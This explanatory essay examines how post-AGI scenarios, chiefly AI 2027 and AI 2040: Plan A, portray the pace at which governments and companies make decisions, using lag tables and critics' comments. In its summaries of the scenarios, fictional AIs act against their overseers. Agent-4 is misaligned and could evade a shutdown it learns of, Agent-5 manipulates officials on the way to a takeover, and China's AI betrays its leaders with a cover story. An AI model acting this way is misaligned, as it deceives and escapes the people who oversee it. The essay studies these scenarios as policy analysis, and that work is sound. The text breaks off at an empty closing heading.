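# How post-AGI scenarios depict the decision tempo of governments and companies

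## What decision tempo means and how to read it in a scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Since at least 2021, forecasters, think tanks and government offices have written scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how the future might go as AGI arrives and in the post-AGI period. In many of these stories, AI research advances by years in a single week, while committees, legislatures, agencies and company boards keep roughly their present schedules. The author may have a reason for that, or may have pictured Congress or a board of directors as it is now and never asked whether it would change.

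### AGI, the intelligence explosion and research speed-up

People disagree about where AGI begins. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the term is deliberately vague. Some people think current models already qualify, while others list things those models cannot do. Kokotajlo defined superintelligence, which did not exist at the time, more precisely as AI that beats the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper.

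The more important idea for institutions is the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or weeks. Companies use AI for AI research, which produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes how this could happen without new computer chips, which sceptics often say take too long to design and build. In its account, AI keeps finding software improvements that make systems far more capable on existing chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the same research group, treats a century of technological progress in under a decade as likely. It uses a thought experiment, in which the years since 1925 are compressed into ten, to introduce the concern that human thinking and many institutional schedules would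 not speed up along with the technology.

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than it would with people alone. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a speed-up of 1.5 means that one week with AI yields what 1.5 weeks would yield without it, including time spent waiting for experiments. The figure covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The rest comes from extra computing power, so a speed-up of 10 in algorithms comes to roughly 5 overall. The speed-up is also relative to the pace of human researchers. At a speed-up of 100, discoveries that would have taken people five to ten years take 18 to 37 days, after which the AI researchers meet the same diminishing returns that people would have met.

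Other groups define acceleration differently. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with forecasters on a definition of threefold acceleration based on "effective compute", meaning raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, requires only that AI agents be able to speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anybody uses them that way. Because "3x" may mean different things in different texts, a comparison of the pace of government with the pace of research has to start by checking which kind of research progress the author meant.

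### What the scenario is for

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes scenarios as structured narratives, informed by evidence, about a range of plausible futures. That description covers texts with very different purposes, and a scenario's purpose determines how much a reader can infer from a slow parliament in it.

When a forecast depicts a slow parliament, that pace should be the author's best guess about what will happen. *AI 2027* describes itself as a forecast and aims for predictive accuracy, but its depiction of a legislature that does little has less support than its figures for computing power. The team published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, AI goals and security, but none of politics. When the journalist Jasmine Sun asked about this in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo answered that the team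 had asked people in Washington what they expected and "picked the best guess". In an early draft, California's AI safety bill SB 1047 became law. The bill failed, and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation, which Kokotajlo called reading the tea leaves. The politics also had some basis in about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments and companies.

A scenario written as a recommendation has to be read differently. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose full title adds "Plan A", is a story in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is deliberately a bit optimistic about what governments choose to do, so the swift government action it depicts is not evidence that governments would be swift. The author must still describe steps that could happen in that order,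 and in that time, if people wanted them to. One admiring reader, commenting under the announcement, listed political assumptions that the scenario seems to make without stating them, including that by 2028 national leaders will think of AI as a race with China to superintelligence. The commenter gave more weight to the omission of one possibility, that the American government simply takes over the AI companies.

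Planning aids make the weakest claims about institutions. The Government Office for Science left every British policy intervention out of its five scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against them. The British government's inaction in those scenarios therefore doesn't indicate a decision lag. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios. According to its account of the method, the think tank left out the case in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows because it was less relevant to policy, not because it was unlikely.

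A warning depicts an outcome the author wants people to prevent. The mechanism is the part that needs to be realistic, because readers have to believe the failure could happen that way. A slow government may be part of what the author is warning about. Readers sometimes confuse these purposes. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, but Axios' *First look* (2026), an early news report on it, called it a "warning" in its headline.

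### Reading a lag from dates

Decision tempo is how quickly an institution goes from learning of a problem to acting on it, and how often it can do so. Decision lag, a narrower measure, is the time between a triggering event and the decision that responds to it. Most scenarios give enough dates to work out at least a rough lag. The example that follows is an invented story about a company, a regulator and a dangerous model.

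| Date | Event | Days since the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A company's tests show that its new model can guide an amateur in making a dangerous virus (trigger) | 0 |
| 10 March | The company tells the regulator | 7 |
| 24 March | The regulator opens an inquiry (first response) | 21 |
| 20 April | Staff finish a draft order, and a 30-day public comment period begins | 48 |
| 2 June | The regulator's board, which meets on the first Tuesday of each month, votes for the order (binding decision) | 91 |
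| 1 July | The company has to restrict access (effect) | 120 |

The decision lag is 91 days, or 13 weeks. Stopping the count at the inquiry would give 21 days, and waiting for the effect would give 120. Using different endpoints for two scenarios could therefore wrongly make one government look about six times slower than the other. The 91 days also include a week before the regulator hears anything, which is the company's delay. The regulator's own lag, counted from 10 March, is 84 days.

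Multiplying a lag by the research speed-up shows how much human-pace research fits into it. A thirteen-week lag contains 19.5 weeks of research at a speed-up of 1.5, two and a half years at 10, and twelve and a half years at 50, provided the research does not hit its limits first. If the speed-up rises during the lag, the research has to be added up week by week. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* does the reverse, starting from the time people alone would need between two milestones and simulating a gradually rising speed-up to get the calendar time.

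Suppose the regulator now has an AI adviser, a system that prepares analysis and options for a human who still decides. If the adviser finishes the draft order in one day, on 25 March, the comment period closes on 24 April, the board votes on 5 May, and the lag falls from 13 weeks to nine. It falls no further because the comment period and the board's calendar are fixed steps, parts of a decision that AI help cannot shorten under present rules. Under delegation, the regulator would let an AI system issue the order itself, with or without human review afterwards. That might cut the lag to hours, but it would also change who decides.

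Real scenarios are messier than the table. Many date events only by month, so a trigger in "February" and a decision in "April" may be anywhere from 32 to 88 days apart. Some never mention a particular institution, such as the legislature, so the reader can't tell whether the author thought it did nothing or didn't consider it.

### Constraint, habit and choice

A slow institution in a scenario is a reasoned constraint if the author gives a cause for the slowness that would persist after advanced AI arrives, and an unexamined habit if it is slow only because the author pictured institutions as they are now. This distinction applies to individual depictions, since one text can contain both. For example, an author might carefully explain why a treaty takes a year to verify, then have a bill spend the summer in committee only because bills do so today.

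*AI 2040* shows almost nothing important happening in domestic regulation until Washington and Beijing reach a deal. Kokotajlo, one of its writers, told Lawfare that he half regretted this. He thinks serious domestic rules would realistically come earlier and would make the deal easier to get, so the slow domestic lawmaking in the story looks like habit rather than a prediction he would defend.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, makes the broader criticism that the scenario, like most science fiction, is likely to depict a world more relatable and easier for humans to understand than the one we will get. This is an expectation about the genre, not a finding about any particular committee or court. The reviewer largely endorses the plan's advice.

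A third possibility is that an author knows institutions could move faster, or more strangely, but keeps them slow for the sake of the story or to keep readers persuaded. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, came close to describing this in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He said the team tried to avoid a story that was "too normal" and probably did not go far enough, and that stranger events would have given critics more ammunition. His remark shows that the team knew of this pressure, but he did not say that it decided what went into the scenario. Kokotajlo told Sun that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging but that the events remained the team's best guess, which counts against this possibility.

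Lifland also described a mistake that writers can make without any motive. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the likeliest continuation each month will always leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. The same arithmetic applies to emergency sessions, overnight decrees and sudden nationalisations, each of which is improbable in any particular month. Always choosing the most probable next step is a kind of unexamined habit, and it leads even imaginative writers to depict governments as calmer and more regular than those writers expect.

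### Five checks

No single test sorts these cases. Five questions, put to each slow institution in a scenario, get most of the way.

1. Does the author state a cause for the slowness? AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* sets a similar standard for policy stories: if a government or company passes up a move that would serve its interests, the reason should be explicit. Ignorance and failure to coordinate are both acceptable reasons. One reader objected there that some leaders act on ego or whim, so that incentives predict little. That is fair, but "this president is erratic" is also a cause, and an author can write it down. It would explain sudden action as easily as delay.

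2. Would the cause survive good AI advisers? "Staff need six weeks to read the evidence" would not. An election date would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects advisers to help significantly while human brains and institutional schedules go on limiting decisions. Distrust sits somewhere in between, because a politician may follow only the advice that already appeals. And fixed steps are fixed only under present rules. If a legislature could waive a notice period in an emergency, the author has to explain why, in this emergency, it does not.

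3. Do different institutions move at different speeds for stated reasons? A president can sign an order in an afternoon, a two-chamber legislature has to pass the same text twice, and a chief executive may need nobody's vote. When all of them take "a few months", habit is the likelier explanation, though a story told in monthly instalments can flatten real differences too.

4. Does the depicted lag fit the historical record? The comparison has to be like with like, emergency orders with emergency orders and treaties with treaties. A good fit shows that the author knows how institutions have behaved, and leaves open whether they would go on behaving that way. A misfit is more telling. If governments have acted faster than this without any AI help, the extra delay needs a cause of its own.

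5. Would the plot fail if the institution were faster? Move the regulator's vote in the invented story from 2 June to 10 March and see what is left. If the catastrophe disappears, the delay is carrying the story and needs the most argument. If nothing much changes, the delay is scenery, and even a thoughtless one does little harm. Readers have to run this check for themselves, because, as AI Futures Project concedes, a scenario does not show which of its details are load-bearing. Authors can run it as well. While drafting *AI 2040*, the team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI matched the best human programmers, and then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not yet exist. They went back and wrote a crash programme to build it into an earlier part of the story.

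## The dates and decisions in AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a good text for trying these checks because it dates most events by month and its footnotes often explain why an official or a company chose one action over another. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, as it builds a series of AI systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to keep up. In September 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones the company tried to give it. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent series, Safer-1 to Safer-4, which stays under human control.

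AI Futures Project has since moved its dates. In a note added to the web version on 22 November 2025, it explained that 2027 had been the most likely year for AGI at the time of publication and that the writers' median estimates were somewhat later. An encyclopaedia entry, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, lists a further forecast update from 31 December 2025 and a Guardian report from the following week that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. A later start doesn't change the gaps between triggers and decisions, but it does change which elections fall within the story. If everything happened two years later, the story would include the 2030 congressional elections and miss the 2028 presidential election, which takes up much of the slowdown ending.

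### The decision log

The table lists the main decisions. "Under a month" means that the trigger and the decision fall in the same monthly chapter, so the real lag could be anywhere from a few hours to four weeks. The Defense Production Act, which appears in November 2027, is a 1950 American law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

| Date | Trigger | Who decides, and what | Lag | Reason given |
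|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid 2026 | Party hawks warn that China is falling behind | China's General Secretary starts to merge the country's AI research | Unclear; the merger takes about a year | The race can no longer be ignored |
| Late 2026 | AI becomes useful for cyber work and data analysis | The Department of Defense contracts OpenBrain | Unclear; integration is slow | Bureaucracy and procurement rules |
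| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government | The President holds off on nationalisation and adds security terms to the contract | Under a month | Advisers say nationalisation would kill the golden goose |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team; the President authorises cyberattacks | Under a month | Preventing more thefts; retaliation |
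| By May 2027 | Research secrets are easy to pass on by word of mouth | The defence contract requires security clearances | Two months to comply | Espionage |
| July 2027 | Rival companies fall behind and ask for immediate regulation | Nobody acts | No decision | OpenBrain already has the President's support |
| August 2027 | AI visibly dominates AI research | The White House tightens chip exports, wiretaps OpenBrain staff and draws up emergency plans | Under a month | Fear of losing to China |
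| September 2027 | The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 | OpenBrain's leaders leave it running | Open until the October vote | Circumstantial evidence; DeepCent is two months behind |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo | Congress issues subpoenas; the White House sets up a joint Oversight Committee | Under a month | Misalignment, job losses, one company's power |
| October 2027 | Researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4 | The committee votes 6–4, to continue (race) or to slow down (slowdown) | Under a month | Race: weak evidence and China. Slowdown: public pressure and members' own fears |
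| November 2027 (race) | China offers large concessions for a pause | The President refuses | Under a month | "Why stop when we are winning?" |
| November 2027 (slowdown) | OpenBrain's lead shrinks | The President uses the Defense Production Act to move five rivals' computing power to OpenBrain | Under two months from the vote | The rivals' leaders agree to it |
| December 2027 (slowdown) | China wants a mutual slowdown | Diplomats debate the options and the two sides do nothing | No decision | Neither side wants to seem weak or trusts the other's compliance |
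| February 2028 (slowdown) | Safer-3 sets out three strategies | The President chooses to outrace China | Under a month | A deal should still be possible if war threatens |
| 2028 (race) | New medicines arrive weekly | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed" | Not given | None |
| June–July 2028 (slowdown) | A summit stalls and the two countries' AIs bargain directly | Both governments accept a treaty | One to two months | Believable verification; public opinion |
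| November 2028 (slowdown) | The calendar | Voters elect the Vice President to the presidency | Fixed date | None needed |

Most of these decisions are quick. The American executive branch rarely takes more than a month to decide anything, and in the slowdown ending it must often decide within days. October 2027 alone contains the leak, the subpoenas, the creation of the committee, the researchers' briefing, the vote, the vetting of several dozen outside experts, the questioning and shutdown of Agent-4, and the training of Safer-1, or about one step every four days on average. The vetting is the oddest step, because it takes a couple of weeks at most, whereas OpenBrain's own employees had two months to get clearances in the spring and some lost their jobs over it. An emergency might well explain the difference, but the vetting is described only as happening "quickly".

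AI 2027 is inconsistent about the timing of one decision. In the November chapter of the race ending, Agent-5 easily persuades the Oversight Committee, partly because the committee had decided "months ago" that things were probably fine. That vote took place in October, so it was at most 60 days old and could have been a few weeks old. The phrase may survive from a draft with different dates. The error is small, but it means that lags computed from the text are only approximate.

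### What a delay costs

In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, a four-week decision corresponds to about four years of progress, and a two-day decision to about three and a half months. The next table applies the same two delays to other points in the story, using the research speed-up that AI 2027 gives for each.

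| Date | Research speed-up | Progress during a two-day decision | Progress during a four-week decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 3 | 6 days | 12 weeks |
| June 2027 | 10 | 20 days | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 7 weeks | 1.9 years |
| September 2027 | About 50 | 3.5 months | 4 years |
| Late October 2027 (slowdown, with Safer-1) | 20 | 40 days | 1.5 years |
| February 2028 (slowdown) | 200 | 1.1 years | 15 years |

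During the month the President hesitates in February 2027, research advances as much as it normally would in about three months. A month's hesitation a year later would allow about 15 years of research. These figures are upper limits because they count only better algorithms. The four years of algorithmic progress in September amount to roughly two years of AI progress overall, and OpenBrain is about to reach the limits of Agent-4's design.

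The arithmetic also assumes that research continues while people deliberate. If the committee suspended Agent-4 before debating what to do, OpenBrain's research would stop or fall back to an older model, and the company would lose part of its two-month lead over DeepCent. A four-week suspension would use up about half of that lead. OpenBrain's executives resist a pause for this reason, and the slowdown ending supports their concern: OpenBrain spends October on a weaker model, and by December the two companies are level. The concerned researchers ask for a halt to all internal use, while the CEO proposes to continue at almost full speed with extra monitoring. Nobody in the story proposes suspending Agent-4 only for the days the committee needs to decide, which would have used up about 3% of the lead for every two days.

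Some of these lags affect the plot more than others. The October vote happens at the same time and by the same margin in both endings, and two members' votes decide whether humanity survives or goes extinct. A faster committee that voted the wrong way would have made no difference. The February delay matters more, because China steals Agent-2 soon after the President sets new security terms, which "come too late". The active part of the theft lasts less than two hours. Had the terms taken effect in time to prevent it, DeepCent would not have had Agent-2 and would probably have been more than two months behind in the autumn. That two-month gap is the main argument against a pause. AI 2027 attributes the delay to the President's decision to listen to technology industry advisers who wanted the government to keep its distance.

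### Why the White House acts and Congress does not

In AI 2027, the White House can act within weeks because it uses legal instruments that need no vote. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that the Oversight Committee is an amendment to a defence contract that OpenBrain signed in 2026. When officials first consider using the Defense Production Act, in August 2027, another footnote says that taking data centres from unwilling chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". By November the chief executives have agreed to accept token payments and bring no lawsuits, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure. In both cases, AI 2027 gives a reason why an obstacle that would normally take months or years to overcome does not arise.

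AI 2027 explains its special economic zones less carefully. In both endings, America and China set up these zones in 2028 for robot factories and laboratories because each fears the other's military build-up. The governments waive the usual red tape there, so rules that would ordinarily take years to change stop applying. In the race ending, AI also acts as central planner in the zones. But no statute, vote or court case creates the American zones, and no state or landowner objects to them. The scenario should explain how government becomes fast enough to do this, just as it would need to explain a delay.

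In the race ending of AI 2027, the FDA is "excruciatingly slow" in the same year that the government clears the way for a million new robots a month. AI 2027 gives no reason for the delay, though a reader could supply one, such as the time human bodies take to respond in a trial. On the definitions used here, the delay is an unexamined habit, although the phrase may be no more than a joke about the FDA. The slowdown ending does not repeat the complaint, and superintelligent "bureaucrats" assist the agency, so AI 2027 evidently attributes some of the delay to paperwork.

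In AI 2027, Congress does little beyond issuing subpoenas in October 2027 and, in the slowdown ending, passing a few payments for displaced workers like those of the COVID period. AI 2027 explains why in a footnote to February 2027, when OpenBrain is courting the executive branch as the only body able to stop it. The footnote describes Congress and the courts as "too slow, too divided", deferential to the President and "too out of the loop".

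Secrecy, division and deference are causes, but "too slow" only restates what needs explaining. Secrecy has the most support in the text. Fifty government officials know what Agent-2 can do: 15 from the White House, ten each from the departments of defence and energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the AI Safety Institute. None is a legislator or a judge. After the newspapers get the story in October, subpoenas go out quickly, within the month. From then on, only division and deference can explain why so little follows. Good AI advisers would remove neither. An adviser can summarise a bill overnight, but it cannot give a majority to the opposition party, which is keenest to stop AI. So the absence of a law is a reasoned constraint, though the argument for it is only half a line in a footnote.

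The word "slow" comes up again at a campaign town hall in September 2028, when the Vice President responds to an opponent's call for Congress to control the most powerful AIs by saying that Congress "would be much too slow". The public has had a superhuman AI since May, so a shortage of analysis can no longer be the reason. The Vice President also has an interest in the answer, because the President and several allies sit on the committee that Congress would replace. An appendix on who ends up ruling describes how Congress could gain real influence if some members of a divided committee alert it to what the others are planning. The appendix doesn't raise the time it takes to pass a bill as a concern. Axios reported in its article on the later *AI 2040* that the actual vice president, JD Vance, has read *AI 2027*.

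The research supplements to AI 2027 contain little about how quickly governments and companies make decisions. The security forecast comes closest to examining how an organisation decides, since AI 2027 refers readers to it after stating that OpenBrain's security staff mostly cannot impose measures that would slow research. None of the supplements covers politics.

AI 2027 says that the progress it describes for 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI better than every human at everything, could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. It gives no such range for the political steps. If AI progress were five times slower, the ten months from January to October 2027 would become more than four years, with two congressional elections in them. The scenario would then need to explain more fully why Congress had done nothing except issue subpoenas.

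### Inside OpenBrain

By the summer of 2027 the people at OpenBrain can hardly follow their own company's research. They wake up each morning to another week of progress. When they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply with a report showing that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. The researchers work longer hours and take shifts around the clock to keep up, and they are the only people in the story whose schedule visibly changes to match the AI's.

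In AI 2027, the people in charge of OpenBrain keep making decisions as they did before. By September, Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity, yet the question of whether to shut it down still goes through an internal memo, "a series of extremely tense meetings", and then a committee. If the memo circulated in mid-September and the committee voted in mid-October, the company and the government together took about 30 days to decide. In that time, Agent-4 and its copies did a little over four years of algorithmic research. OpenBrain's board of directors takes no part in the decision. AI 2027 mentions the board only once, to compare humans' position relative to the AIs with the board's position relative to the company, which it describes as roughly the same.

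Some of this slowness has a good reason, and the best-argued delay in the scenario is the time people need to check AI work. In April 2027, people already need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. Agent-2 helps, but it is less intelligent than Agent-3. By October, OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers in its secret project and a vast number of Agent-3 copies that can write and run experiments for them. Human judgement is in short supply because the researchers cannot rely on Agent-3 to tell a real solution from one that merely looks good. Faster AI does not remove this constraint, since people cannot simply let one AI they doubt decide whether to trust another.

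Checking Agent-4 takes time, but deciding what to do with it in the meantime doesn't have to. AI 2027 gives no reason for the weeks of meetings except the executives' reluctance to lose ground to China. OpenBrain can move quickly, as it does in July when it gives outside evaluators a week with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, before releasing it to the public. Their preliminary results suggest that the model is extremely dangerous, since after some retraining it can guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon, but the story doesn't describe any tense meetings about this risk.

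### When AI advisers arrive

OpenBrain gets AI advice before the government does. An appendix to AI 2027 describes Agent-3 helping with the company's strategy in the months after June 2027, suggesting how to divide up resources and how to handle the government. The executives are sceptical at first but defer to it more as its short-term advice proves good. Its usefulness is limited because it is not yet superhuman and tends to flatter, which does most harm on decisions whose effects are hard to measure.

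In government, AI advisers become important only in December 2027 in the race ending and in February 2028 in the slowdown ending. The public has had Agent-3-mini since July, and in August the White House gives even its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3. Yet the President's staff make no recorded use of either model in the autumn, and the Oversight Committee apparently reaches its 6–4 decision without any AI advice. Members might have had good grounds for refusing it, given what they were voting on, but AI 2027 does not mention any. It explains why AI advice had limits inside the company, but not why officials facing the most important decision of the year did not ask for it.

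Once AI advisers arrive, they cut the time needed to prepare a decision to almost nothing. In February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 are running at 75 times human speed. They keep finished reports ready on the hundred questions an official is most likely to ask, and they can answer an unexpected one a hundred times faster than the best human analysts. The President asks for a way forward and gets three options: do nothing and let China win, race hard, or make a deal. He still consults his human advisers and the committee, in much the same way as a year earlier, and then chooses to race hard.

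AI 2027 depicts the US and China reaching a treaty only after their AIs take over the negotiating. Human diplomats fail to get a slowdown in December 2027. They try again in June 2028, with AIs advising the Americans through earpieces and the Chinese on laptops, but the talks stall over whether China's AI is secretly misaligned. In July the two AIs negotiate with each other, without the emotion or history that weighs on people, and bring back an agreement that both governments accept. Carrying it out takes several months, because each country has to replace its chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. By this stage the AIs are no longer only advising. China's AI has betrayed the country's leaders and told them a cover story, so they do not know what it has agreed to.

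In the race ending, AI advisers take over without changing how government looks. Cabinet members, generals and the most powerful members of Congress talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. Those who refuse lose out to rivals who accept its help, so adoption doesn't require persuading everyone. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it, which is close to delegating those decisions.

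Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup as early as December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it works more slowly through the existing political establishment. According to a footnote, it cares far more about reliability than about speed, since a delay of a few years hardly reduces what it can eventually gain in space. Familiar institutions therefore persist in a world of superintelligence because they suit the AI that controls them. This explanation is unusual, and it gives the race ending a better justification for its ordinary-looking politics than most of the earlier chapters have.

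### The critics and the replies

Max Harms's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is one of the most detailed critiques of the scenario. It appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series of single-author essays that do not speak for the institute. Harms largely agrees with the scenario about the danger but thinks its government pays too much attention to AI. He does not believe that AI will be the Trump administration's second priority in February 2027, though it might be the Pentagon's, and he finds a President who defers to advisers "too sane/predictable". He expects governments to be mostly oblivious in July. In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October, which he takes as a sign that most people still aren't taking it seriously.

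He is also suspicious of stories in which a country "wakes up". He thinks people rarely change their outlook suddenly without a major event, and that society as a whole shifts gradually. That counts against the August chapter, in which the reality of the intelligence explosion "hits the White House" within a month, although the chapter attributes this to the pace of the preceding months, which had become impossible to ignore.

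Harms is more favourable about the October decisions. He says an Oversight Committee "seems plausible", and he thinks the same of partial nationalisation through defence contracts with strict conditions. But he expects a government project that brings the companies together to "take time", and AI systems at the level of Agent-4 to appear while it is still going on. The speed of the American consolidation is a real weakness in the scenario. China takes about a year to merge its AI research, even though its government can simply order the merger. America closes the AGI projects of five competing companies and transfers most of their computing power within November 2027. The rivals' consent explains why there are no lawsuits, but not how so many organisations and data centres combine in a few weeks.

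Harms also suspects that an organisation of AIs would slow down as it grew. He predicts "managerial bloat", with more and more computing power used to coordinate the work of individual AIs. If he is right, the 50-fold speed-up is too high for September and every delay in the table matters less.

None of this is a claim that institutions will be uniformly slow. MIRI's essay calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and lists missing events such as a war, a criminal chief executive and a Congress that "passes insane regulations". Harms thinks such shocks can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Lifland's arithmetic about unlikely events explains why the story leaves them out.

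AI Futures Project responds to its critics in the post *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. It concedes that the quality of the Trump administration's policy varies wildly, but cites a recent reversal on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China as evidence that the administration sometimes takes good advice about AI. This one decision shows that the White House can listen, but the scenario requires more than that. The team does not address Harms's point about how long a government project would take.

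Anton Leicht, another critic in the same post, argues that a backlash from society will slow AI as it becomes more important. The team agrees that the effect is real but expects most of the development to happen in secret, during an intelligence explosion lasting only about a year. The argument in the footnote on Congress, that the legislature would stay passive, also depends on secrecy and would be much weaker if the companies' progress became public early.

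Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why, in the slowdown ending, Agent-4 let the committee lock the shared memory through which its copies communicate, since it would surely know that it had been caught. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication but left the story unchanged. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at company politics, and that escaping earlier would have been very risky. He also suggested that the committee might have decided in secret and acted before Agent-4 found out. "Hopefully they would be smart enough to do that," he wrote. If Agent-4 could have talked its way out, he said, the result would be the race ending, so the objection counts against the plausibility of the slowdown ending.

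At 50 times human speed, each copy of Agent-4 has about four days to think during a two-hour committee meeting. The committee cannot outpace it, so the members have to keep it from learning that a decision is coming. But Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and monitors its network, and engineers have to prepare the lock. AI 2027 does not explain where the committee met or how its order reached those engineers without Agent-4 noticing.

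## Government and treaty schedules in later scenarios

In *AI 2027*, officials have weeks to make decisions while AI research advances by years. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments address the same mismatch by slowing AI down until a decision that takes months is no longer fatal. They hardly speed up their own decisions.

### The dates in Plan A

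In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which Kokotajlo told Lawfare matters but does not end the race. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates debate five strategies. Plan D is a flat-out race. Plan C gives up a few months for safety while staying ahead of China, and Plan B adds attempts to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage. Plan A is a deal under which both countries continue developing AI, cautiously and in full view of each other. Plan S shuts down frontier development. The unnamed winner chooses Plan A.

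In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo described the deal as coming in 2029, with a halt of about six months that year while the two countries set up ways to check on each other. Development then resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. By about 2035, AI matches top human professionals in almost every field, and the countries pause again to work on alignment.

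Accounts differ on the timing of this second pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, places it in the mid-2030s and says it lasts about ten years, which would take it past 2040. Kokotajlo put it in the late 2030s. Either way, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

Just before that, people hand AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders keep day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Alexander's reason is that the worst remaining dangers come from people. The arrangement also divides decisions sensibly by speed, since a launch order may leave only minutes to object, while most policy can wait.

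The intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover, but Alexander admits that it comes so quickly only for narrative flow. He thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that long.

### Why this speed

When research is slower, less progress happens while a decision is pending. In AI 2027, research is sped up 50-fold in September 2027, so a four-week argument takes as long as about four years' worth of algorithmic progress. Plan A prohibits the runaway research behind such speed-ups, so progress during the same argument would be much closer to four weeks' worth.

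Economic output still roughly doubles every year, which is the most that governments allow, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. A "citizen's dividend" replaces wages. It is tied to the supply of computing power, so by Astral Codex Ten's figures it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, doubling about every four months. Congress would always be behind if it had to vote on each increase, but it only has to approve the formula once. This is one of the few devices in any of these scenarios that lets a slow legislature keep up with a fast economy.

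The schedule is meant to be slow enough to avoid losing control of AI, but fast enough to finish before the deal can collapse or a secret project can reach an intelligence explosion on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss. The team thinks such a project would need more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university could afford. Alexander concludes that the governments have a decade or two.

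Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a further reason why society would lag behind AI. The AIs would think at 100 times human speed, he argued, but people would still think at their own, so centuries of social progress would not fit into a year. Because people would have AI assistants, he expects a pace somewhere in between, which would seem very rapid to the people living through it and like "hidebound tradition" to the AIs. This is a clear example of a reasoned constraint, because an adviser cannot speed up the person who has to take in the advice.

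### What the AI advisers are for

Slowing AI gives governments time, but they may not use it. Alexander raises this doubt himself and answers it with AI "superforecasters". In his scenario, today's forecasting tools grow into a wide range of advisers that voters, politicians and journalists consult about a policy's likely effects. If people have good grounds to trust them, the advisers can credibly predict that a proposal will work and that the alternative is mass poverty or worse, which eases the usual deadlock.

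Advisers have a bigger job in Plan A than in AI 2027, where they mainly help governments prepare decisions faster. In Plan A they are supposed to reduce the disagreement that prevents a decision. Carl Shulman, who writes on advanced AI, has also argued that they could have this effect. It might work on voters who oppose a policy because they misjudge its results, but people who expect to lose from the policy can believe the forecast and still oppose it.

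The advisers also arrive too late for the hardest decision. The deal has to happen in 2029, when a run of alarming incidents persuades leaders to sign, but the advisers don't appear until the 2030s. Reliable lie detection, which would let leaders prove that they are not cheating, comes in 2037, eight years after they sign. The LessWrong reviewer who largely endorses the plan expects AI to make political decisions more thoughtful on roughly this timetable, but adds that the effect comes only just in time in the story, and that it is very uncertain when it will come and how soon people will need it.

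### Scenario scrutiny and an America that chooses well

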